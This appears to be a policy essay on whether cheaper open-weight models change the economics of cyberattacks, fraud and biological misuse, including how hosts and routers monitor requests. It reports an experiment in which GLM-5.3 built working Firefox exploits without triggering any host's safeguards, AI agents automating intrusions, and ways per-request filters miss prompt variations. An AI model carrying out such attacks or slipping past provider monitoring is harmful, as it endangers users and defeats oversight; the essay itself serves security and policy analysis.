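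*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) predicts that automation will make smaller victims profitable by removing the need for skilled staff. At the time, gangs were concentrating on prominent targets, with average payouts above $2 million. The paper's prototype used language models to run an extortion attack from start to finish. A run took 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, and the paper notes that small open-weight models could bring this close to zero. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that automation and lower marginal costs have historically caused the most disruptive changes in attackers' behaviour.

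The prediction is plausible, but it depends mostly on costs other than tokens. The prototype used less than 1/4,000 of the tokens AISI allowed for one network run, so $0.70 is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a real company. A criminal also has to collect and launder the money, and may owe a share to whoever supplied the ransomware (about 20% in the risk model's example). If those steps cost more than $1,000 per victim, the dentist would not be worth attacking even if tokens were free.

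An attacker saves more by replacing human labour than by switching to cheaper tokens. The risk model assumes that a Russian security professional earns about $30,000 a year, or roughly $15 an hour. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to attack its simulated company, which would cost $300 at that rate. Even the run on Claude Opus cost less than a third of that, although the expert would have finished the attack and the models AISI priced did not. Once a model can do the whole job, it will cost less than the expert even at closed-model prices, and cheaper open-weight tokens will save comparatively little more.

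### Six versions of Firefox

The most detailed evidence on the cost of a finished attack comes from an Epoch AI experiment published on 29 October 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model exploited the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix in its source code and users receiving the update.

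To imitate an unsophisticated hacker, the researchers gave the model only what was public on the day of release for each version of Firefox, some simple tools and up to 48 hours per version. The model then worked without further help. It succeeded if its attack could take a file from the computer of someone who only visited a web page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attack cost about $1,000 at hosts' prices, and the fastest took 12 hours. No host's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked like a real attack.

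The $1,000 excludes most of what Epoch AI spent on its Firefox research, which cost more than $100,000, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. In the formula, *S* was about a hundred times the cost of one attack. The total works out to at least $17,000 for each of the six versions.

An attacker might spend much less on preparation than Epoch AI did, because Epoch AI was trying to find out whether the attack was possible and an attacker now knows that it is. A price cut would also help most with preparation, because Epoch AI spent the $100,000 on tokens. If prices fell by 90% and nothing else changed, someone repeating the whole project would pay $10,000 before the first success and $100 for each later success.

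But preparation loses its value when the target changes. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) says it is unclear whether similar attacks would work on that version, though the researchers think the fix makes them substantially harder. An attacker who had spent $100,000 in September might have had to repeat some of that spending in November.

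The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, even after Epoch AI spent about another $100,000. At least with that model and those instructions, the success rate was too low for cheap tokens to make up for. Ament and colleagues do not treat this failure as good evidence that Chrome is safe, since a stronger model or better prompts might have succeeded.

Anthropic reported a very different figure for Chrome. According to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The most likely reason is that the tasks were different. ExploitBench, one of the tests Anthropic used, gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's engine, whereas Epoch AI's agent had to get from public information to a user's files. The $20.40 may also be the price of one successful run, excluding failed runs. If only one run in ten works, the cost per success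 is ten times as high.

Over the summer, the hardest exploits were beyond even Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It could not reach the top levels of ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so a lower price would not have helped an attacker who needed those levels. That changed in August, when GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about one in eight of Anthropic's attempts.

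### Price or access

GLM-5.3 is cheap, but this sort of attack was already affordable on a closed model. Anthropic studied the patch gap with its own models in June. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and complete attacks from eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. A lone operator could handle a month's fixes in an afternoon "for a few thousand dollars", according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*.

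That cost is of a similar order to Epoch AI's. Anthropic says a shortage of expertise used to hold attackers back at this step, and that frontier models have largely removed this obstacle. But only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's public models built exploits only after the company switched off their safeguards. GLM-5.3 mainly widened the range of people who could buy the ability to build exploits.

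An attacker who distrusted hosts could rent a machine instead. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 350 GB and fits on a machine with eight H200s, which cost around $1,770 for 48 hours at November's median rent. If one such machine could match the hosts' speed, avoiding every host would add less than $800 to the cost of an attack on Firefox. Someone willing to spend $1,000 could probably afford the extra amount too.

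Cutting the price of GLM-5.3 in half would therefore help a serious attacker much less than its release did. Likewise, a tax or minimum price would have to multiply the cost many times over to deter a group that earns $165,000 per victim, and it would hurt students and small companies long before it was high enough to do so. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that someone has already built a tool that turns security patches into exploits.

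### Fraud and influence campaigns

There is much less evidence on the effect of price outside hacking. For fraud, the closest thing to a measurement is *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of trading programs that use language models to read the news. An attacker buys or sells first, then plants a false story and profits when the programs trade on it. Writing the story costs less than a cent. In the study's simulation, each program that reads it makes about $16,000 of trades, which earns the attacker about $10.

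If 100 such programs use the same news feed, the attacker makes $1,000 from a story that cost a cent. Free tokens would increase that profit by at most a cent. The attacker's main obstacle is getting a false story into a feed that trading programs rely on.

Price could matter more in scams that need a long conversation. Suppose an agent uses 200,000 tokens on each person it talks to, mostly from rereading earlier messages, and one person in 1,000 pays. At the average price on OpenRouter in early January, $0.88 per million tokens, it would spend $176 on tokens for each victim. At November's $0.14, it would spend $28. If the average victim lost $100, the scam would have gone from losing money to making it. The token count and response rate are guesses, and a scammer also needs phone numbers or accounts and a way to receive money. But this kind of fraud has the features that make price matter: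 many targets, many attempts, and a result that a program can check, which is whether the payment arrived.

Text for influence campaigns was already cheap. A million posts of 100 words each come to about 133 million tokens, which would cost $2,000 at Kimi K3's launch price for output and $67 at GPT-6 Luna's. The difference would not matter to a government, and a small political group could probably raise the larger sum. Both would still need attentive readers and accounts that the platforms don't delete. Success is also hard to measure, because clicks don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Price might matter more if a campaign held long personal conversations with millions of people, which would cost about as much per person as the scam. These conclusions rest on arithmetic, and records from real campaigns could prove them wrong.

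### Biological misuse

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates on written biology tasks, such as answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. That could raise *q* in the formula, the chance that someone without much training succeeds.

The price of the advice hardly matters. At Kimi K3's launch price, $15 buys about 750,000 words of output, more than most people could read, let alone carry out. An attacker would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and time for failed experiments. No program can confirm from the text alone that a protocol works, so an attacker can't try 300 versions overnight and keep the best. An agent could compare many designs on a computer, but somebody would have to make and test the ones it chose.

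If a project spends $100 on tokens and $50,000 on everything else, making the tokens free saves 0.2%. People concerned about biological misuse therefore have almost no reason to worry about falling prices. They have more reason to care about what a model knows, which the experiments with filtered training data examined, and whether it refuses.

### Defenders buy the same tokens

The usual reply to worries about cheap hacking is that defenders pay the lower price too. Defenders already find and fix flaws with AI's help. A Firefox release in April fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, on the result: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified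 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

Both models are closed, so these successes are evidence that AI helps defenders, but not that low prices do. Epoch AI's experiment offers some evidence on price. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 found the second, unpublished Firefox flaw again in every attempt that needed it. Mozilla could presumably have found it too if it had spent about $1,000 on the same search before a release. One fix then protects every user who installs it, and an attacker has to look for another flaw.

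A defender has the harder task, since an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 20 serious flaws and a scan finds each with a probability of 95%, the chance that it finds them all is only 36%. At 99%, the chance is 82%. Cheaper tokens let a developer scan more often, which brings the chance of finding them all closer to 82%. Attackers who use the same models as defenders will tend to find the same flaws, so any that a scan misses may be hard for attackers to find too.

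But finding flaws faster also produces more fixes for attackers to study. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws by the autumn, and GLM-5.3 still got into every version that Epoch AI tested by starting from the fixes. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them and to shorten the wait. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, a longer interval than the two days GLM-5.3 had. According to KIberblick, the researchers worry most about phones and home and office routers, where updates can take weeks or months. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

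A price cut helps the side that spends a larger share of its budget on tokens. An attacker who has automated everything may spend most of their budget on them. A hospital spends far more on testing an update, finding a time when it can switch off a system, and sending someone to install the update than it does on tokens. *a year to fix security*, a blog post by jyn, argues that "the hard part is deployment", because critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged rollout. Repairing Linux also doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

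AI might eventually help with patching too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations might use agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. Cheap tokens would matter a great deal because thousands of organisations would each pay for their own search. The owner of an old server could also get a patch that its maker no longer provides, but would still have to trust it enough to install it on a machine that runs an essential service.

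## How long defenders have, and what has happened so far

Attackers and defenders pay the same price for tokens, but some defenders get the strongest models months earlier. Under staged access, vetted security teams can use a closed model to hunt for flaws before anyone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. The lag is the time between the teams getting access and the open-weight model's publication. After that, hosts will sell access to the open-weight model cheaply and without lasting safeguards.

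Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A little under five months later, at the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well in Anthropic's tests.

Defenders can't spend the whole lag on repairs. Let *L* be the lag, *a* the wait before a team gets the closed model, *f* the time it needs to find and fix a flaw, and *u* the time users take to install the fix. The time to spare is

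$$M = L - (a + f + u)$$

Suppose the lag is 145 days, access takes 14 days and the fix takes 45. Users then have 86 days to install the fix. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but not much for a waterworks controller that nobody has updated for years.

Each published fix also opens a patch gap, which attackers can use very quickly. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and review code. The flaw let strangers read any file on the server, and attackers were using it the day after it was disclosed. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* points out, however, that attackers need time not only to build an exploit but also to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

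### Measuring the lag

Estimates of the lag run from about two months to seven. Most follow the same pattern. If an open-weight model scores *s<sub>m</sub>* on some test and comes out on date *t<sub>m</sub>*, and *F(t)* is the best closed score on date *t*, then

$$L_m = t_m - \min\{\,t : F(t) \ge s_m\,\}$$

Raschka applies this almost literally, using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had gone on sale on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. His figure of 93 days is the same gap measured on 3 December, and it grows daily until a stronger open-weight model appears. The 64 days matter more to a defender, whose head start ended when the weights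 came out.

By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. There is no steady trend in the lags.

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and measures the length of task that a model can finish half the time. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. The length for open-weight models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and two fitted growth rates are weak evidence for a forecast.

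Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models since January 2026. An Epoch AI page with earlier data puts the gap at three months. The gap is wider on hacking alone. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3's hacking score in October matched what closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

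| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

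Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of skill. In another Epoch AI test, open-weight models are about seven months behind at understanding photos of half-built furniture. Kimi K3, however, took first place in a ranking of models that build web pages. The lag also varies within security. Axios reported in June that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, which would mean almost no lag. The gap has been larger for building exploits, which is harder.

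The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only those the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The lag is longer if a restricted model such as Mythos Preview is counted from the day vetted teams received it, and that date is probably the better starting point for security.

An average can also mislead because the gap widens and narrows over time. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on the benchmarks of its time. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. With each new era, open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model. The lag is therefore longest just after a jump, which is also when closed models can find the most new flaws.

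There may have been such a jump in the past few weeks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no planted flaw. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet. If open-weight models follow in four to seven months, they will match this result between April and July 2027. A security team planning its repairs might reasonably assume four months, since finishing too early would do less harm than finishing too late.

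### From release to a low price

The second delay runs from the release of a model to the day its level of ability is cheap. Nobody seems to have tracked the price of hacking ability over time, so any estimate has to borrow from general tests. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of months until it has fallen by a factor of *k* is

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

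| Price trend | Fall per year | Months to half the price | Months to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level, 60-fold in 45 months (Mozilla) | 3-fold | 7.6 | 25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower estimate | 5-fold | 5.2 | 17 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, strongest models on science questions | 31-fold | 2.4 | 8 |

The last row probably fits best, because the abilities that worry people are new. It suggests that the price falls to a tenth of its original level in about eight months.

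Recent open-weight releases have lowered prices faster at first. At release, GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its closed rivals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1 before its weights were public. Further cuts take longer than the headline prices imply. Ten weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out, the lowest input price was 78% below Moonshot's, but an average agent request with 90% of its input cached cost only 44% less at the cheapest of the hosts compared earlier. Prices can also go back up. Mozilla records that DeepSeek multiplied its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August.

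The first large price cut comes with the open-weight model, or even before it, and further cuts may follow some months later. Those later cuts matter mainly to criminals who attack small victims, so the delay before them gives extra time to small organizations such as dental practices and village schools, but hardly any to banks.

### The warnings of April and Lambert's prediction

The lag is useful only if something bad would happen without it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects warnings from the days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected the model to give attackers previously unknown exploits for nearly all software: "It would be chaos." Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000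 Hours* podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, the result would be "an actual disaster".

Lambert did not dismiss the danger of an open-weight Mythos at the time. His Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats it as a more nuanced case than earlier alarms. The worries about GPT-4, such as biological weapons, were mostly hypothetical, but the risk Mythos posed to computer systems was already real.

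By early October he was more confident. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos set, and that more than a month after the release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a step change. He also said that the people warning about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction, of harm not seen before AI, and were "set up to be wrong".

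September was a poor test of what would have happened in April, though. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, members of Project Glasswing had been finding and repairing flaws for nearly five months. A leak in April would have come before any of those repairs. A quiet September could mean that Mythos was never very dangerous or that the head start worked. The case for delaying the next model is weaker if the first explanation is right and stronger if the second is.

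A month was also too short to tell whether attacks had increased. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported that attacks had risen markedly that September. Victims take time to notice a break-in and longer to report it, so the first weeks after a release will tend to look calm even if attacks are rising.

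### Black October

A run of serious flaws then followed, which people online named "Black October". The best known, PHP2Shell, is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. They let an attacker run code on a server remotely and rate 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that news of them leaked before fixes were ready, forcing an emergency release.

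Another GitLab flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10, could let someone without an account run code on servers that customers manage themselves. It had been present in 12 years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years*, 2026). Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists eight groups of problems from about a week, including one in LiteLLM, the free routing software, and a set of Linux vulnerabilities that somebody accidentally posted in the wrong group chat.

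At least one attacker quickly tried to use the GitLab flaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the volunteers behind Alpine Linux, a small operating system, rebuilt their server after the attempt. They then found that the official GitLab upgrade had still left them exposed, because the flaw was also in their copy of Ruby, the language GitLab runs on.

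It is hard to say which side October's disclosures support. A disclosure is not an attack, and it is safer to know about a flaw that had been in GitLab for 12 years than not to. October would look much the same whether closed models were helping defenders find and fix old flaws before attackers reached them, or attackers were finding the same flaws and defenders were racing to catch up. The disclosures also don't show whether AI found the flaws, let alone which model did.

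On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his prediction but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he is not a security expert. He thought reports of overstretched incident responders were a sign that the system was working. He also said that several things must go wrong at once for harm to occur, citing Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, which would still have required a criminal to lure people to a website.

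He did withdraw the word "fine". He expected an expensive and turbulent "forced industry update to a new way of working with software", and thought he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had said so. He now considered Mowshowitz's warning of "chaos" one of the more reasonable ones, although so far the chaos had been limited to companies that run large digital products. These concessions leave him closer to his more careful critics than the original headline suggested.

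### What the agencies have reported

American agencies described AI-assisted attacks before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) covers an advisory of 19 August about Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. Unidentified hackers were searching the internet for these controllers and preparing AI-generated attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools.

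On 24 November the NCSC published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The post said that since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that direct AI agents through the steps of a break-in, and security teams built them to test their own defences. ARTEX was attracting the most attention, but the NCSC named five others and expected the list to change.

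The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks took services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold for later. But the NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks are noisy and so far easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

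On 5 December, the FBI said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October, and had used ARTEX since at least August. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) lists targeted sectors ranging from banking to semiconductors and law firms. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had said a few days before the FBI's warning that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

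Faisal (2026), in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, describes agents that rework failed requests and use any new password they find without waiting for instructions. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents beyond "numerous", so its warning is hard to compare with other reports.

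ARTEX also shows that a takedown achieves little once software is public. It was released in July, attackers were misusing it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and security teams, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

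### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX is an open-source framework, but the model it runs on could be open-weight or closed. The agencies have said little publicly about which kind it is.

| Event | What the source blames |
|---|---|
| Rise in attacks since September (Martin, on the NCSC) | Frameworks combined with open models or with illegally resold access |
| Campaigns since October (Skinner, on the FBI) | AI agents and ARTEX, with no model named |
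| October break-in at the European Commission (Martin) | Reportedly ARTEX, with no model named |
| Campaign against 395 organisations (Ezra and Zhang) | A cheap open-weight model |
| July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's closed models, during a test |

The NCSC attributed the low cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", but did not say how much each contributes. The resellers sell access to a model without its developer's permission. Withholding weights would not stop them from reselling access to closed models, though the developer of a closed model can still filter the requests and close the account.

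Only the campaign against 395 organisations is clear evidence against open-weight models. The dates don't link the rest to any one release. Attacks rose in September, just after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, but ARTEX and Kimi K3 had both arrived in July, and GLM-5.2 a month before that.

The kind of attack is more informative, because the attacks the NCSC describes did not require finding new flaws or writing exploits for them, the skills that led Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3. They relied on weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which a weaker model can probably find if it is cheap enough to run everywhere. For these weaknesses, the lag had ended long before September, and defenders had already had years to fix them.

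### What would confirm each forecast

On 30 October, Lambert contrasted technology companies having to work extra hard with a world in which "public infrastructure is actually going down". He set no formal test, but only the first outcome would fit his forecast. He had also predicted an acceleration rather than a step change, so a sudden jump in attacks after a release would count against him. The record to early December is closer to the first outcome, but it does not support his earlier remark that little had changed.

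People who want to withhold weights could cite a serious attack as evidence if investigators traced it to an open-weight model and it needed an ability no earlier open-weight model had. A jump in such attacks within weeks of a release would be stronger evidence. They could also fairly count a year with few attacks after a long delay in releasing weights as a success, which makes their forecast harder to refute than Lambert's. To make it testable, someone would have to estimate in advance how many attacks to expect without the delay.

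Some observers think the time for that argument has passed. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities from attackers any longer, and he agreed. He would be proved right if one developer delayed a release and another made that release unnecessary within weeks, and events over the summer came close to that.

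Supporters of duties on hosts and routers need a record of where attackers buy their tokens, because checks and monitoring would miss anyone who runs the weights themselves. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the campaigns. Companies can use the list to recognise an attack, but only the hosts' customer records would show who had paid for the model.

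## What hosts and routers can see and stop

Catching misuse often requires knowing both what a request said and who sent it, but these records are spread over several companies. A router has a record of who paid for a request but normally does not keep the text, and the host that receives the text may not know who sent it.

### What each company can observe

| Company | Customer's identity | Text of requests | Customer's other activity |
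|---|---|---|---|
| Application that runs on its maker's servers | Its own user | All of it | That user's work in the application |
| Router | Whoever holds the account | All of it in passing, though it may store none | The account's requests to every host |
| Host behind a router | The router, and at most a code for the user | All of it | Only the requests it receives |
| Host selling directly | Its own customer | All of it | Only the requests it receives |
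| Developer of an open-weight model that others host | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer of a closed model, on its own service | Its own customer | All of it, often kept for 30 days | All the customer's use of the service |

For every request, OpenRouter stores details such as the number of tokens and the response time. It keeps the text only if the customer opts in or a filter flags possible child sexual abuse material. The exception is some hosts' services that OpenRouter labels "safety retention", for which OpenRouter or the host may keep the text of any request, solely to prevent abuse. Customers can exclude these services in their settings.

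A router can learn a lot without the text of prompts or replies. OpenRouter already identifies agents without it, and could look for a new account that runs hundreds of them day and night. But a startup testing its product might look the same. OpenRouter also keeps activity logs even if a customer asks it to delete them.

A host that receives requests through a router knows much less about who sent them. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that an application can attach an identifier for each of its users. If a host requires one, OpenRouter scrambles the identifier and passes on only the resulting code, so the host can recognise a returning user without learning a name. If the application attaches no identifiers, all its users share one code, and a host that blocks one user may block the rest. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a similar system.

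The company behind an application can often see the most, since it knows the user and can follow a whole task. But the makers of a free coding agent that runs on the user's own computer may see nothing. Some applications also hide the text from the host, which then can't filter it. DuckDuckGo, for example, labels two open-weight models in its chat service "zero provider visibility".

Z.ai can watch for misuse of GLM-5.3 on its own service, but requests to the same model at another host never reach Z.ai. OpenAI can monitor much more of the use of its closed models. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to its *Your data*. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and it can withdraw that approval for a particular customer and model to investigate a severe risk.

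Anthropic went further with its most capable models. In June it began requiring that text be kept for 30 days on every platform that sells them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), although text sent through Amazon or Google stays with that company. Anthropic later relaxed the rule for eligible businesses while it prepared a system to store the text on those businesses' own servers.

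A ban by a closed developer also carries more weight, because someone banned by OpenAI has few other places to buy GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What the companies promise

The table compares a router with two large hosts. It draws on OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Privacy Policy* (2026), and Together AI's December 2025 privacy policy.

| | OpenRouter | DeepInfra | Together AI |
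|---|---|---|---|
| Details a customer gives | Email address or other contact details | Name and email address | Username, email address and other contact details |
| Payment | Stripe, or cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Stripe, or wire transfer for invoices | Outside payment companies |
| Storage of prompts and answers | Off by default, with exceptions for safety | Off by default, with exceptions for abuse, legal duties and some optional features | The customer can switch it off |
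| Misuse filters described | For known child sexual abuse material and malware | None | None |
| Cooperation with authorities | May disclose data on a government's request; reports child sexual abuse material | May disclose data on a government's request; may exchange data with other companies to prevent fraud | May disclose data on a valid request, and tells the customer unless the law forbids it |

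None of these documents describes a routine check of a passport or other official ID. DeepInfra's customers must declare that they are not on a sanctions list, but a criminal can lie. OpenRouter lets a customer buy up to $25,000 of credit in one transaction, about 25 times the cost of an attack on one version of Firefox.

Closed developers ask at least some customers for more information. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to help verify their identity and how they use the service. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells sign-in software.

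OpenRouter and DeepInfra both ban illegal use, malware and the resale of access. OpenRouter also forbids one person from opening several accounts. Neither company's list of banned uses mentions biological weapons, which fall under the general ban on illegal use. DeepInfra bans use in weapons systems, but the same clause covers aircraft navigation and life support, and it mainly protects the company from liability where a technical failure could kill someone.

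Other hosts make similar promises about storage. Fireworks does not keep prompts to open models by default, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* makes an exception for large batch jobs, which lets the company keep rule-breaking content for up to a year in case the police need it.

"Zero data retention" is narrower than it sounds. DeepInfra's *Data Privacy* lets the company log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* does not count text in a host's temporary cache as retained. OpenRouter also screens zero-retention traffic for child sexual abuse material, so a company can filter text while storing almost none of it. The same approach could work for hacking or biology.

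### What outsiders have tested

Outsiders have tested very few of these promises. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider. But from one experiment with one model, we can't tell whether a host has no filter or has one that missed the attack or allowed it as a security exercise.

There was little evidence about enforcement, even for the developers of leading models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that in 2023 all ten developers it covered published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any reason when enforcing them.

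OpenRouter makes independent testing harder by banning red teaming (deliberately trying to break a model's safeguards) unless a researcher applies in writing and gets approval, which often comes within five business days. The rule is understandable because a host cannot tell a researcher from an attacker by the text alone. But a test announced in advance is weaker evidence of how a company treats an ordinary customer.

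Promises about storage are harder still to check, because an outsider cannot see what a host has deleted. DeepInfra says its security meets two common industry standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Those standards concern how a company protects information, so meeting them isn't evidence that it would notice a customer planning an attack.

### How monitoring works

The simplest filter compares a file with a list of known material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes hash matching, which turns each file into a short code and checks it against a library of known abuse images. OpenAI also uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise a category of content, to find images that are not in the library.

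Hash matching works because people share copies of the same image. Requests for help with hacking are worded differently each time, so a filter has to classify them by meaning. It can still get the purpose of a request wrong, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A filter that judges each variation separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Someone has to keep the text, or at least a record of earlier warnings, to see the pattern.

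OpenAI is trying to detect misuse across related requests without keeping customers' text in a form its staff can read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text either in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under an encryption key that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing it.

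A company that hosts open-weight models could copy the idea, but it would have to change how it sells its service. OpenAI approves each customer for zero data retention and can tell that customer to set up suitable storage. DeepInfra, for example, gives zero retention by default to anyone who opens an account.

People can review what the filters flag. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter records each access. A reviewer can also ask the customer for an explanation, which is useful when the request could come from an attacker or a defender.

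The company then has to decide how strongly to respond. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks, and in clearer cases it can block one user of an application. A delay does little harm if the filter was wrong, so a host can use it on weaker evidence than it would need to block someone.

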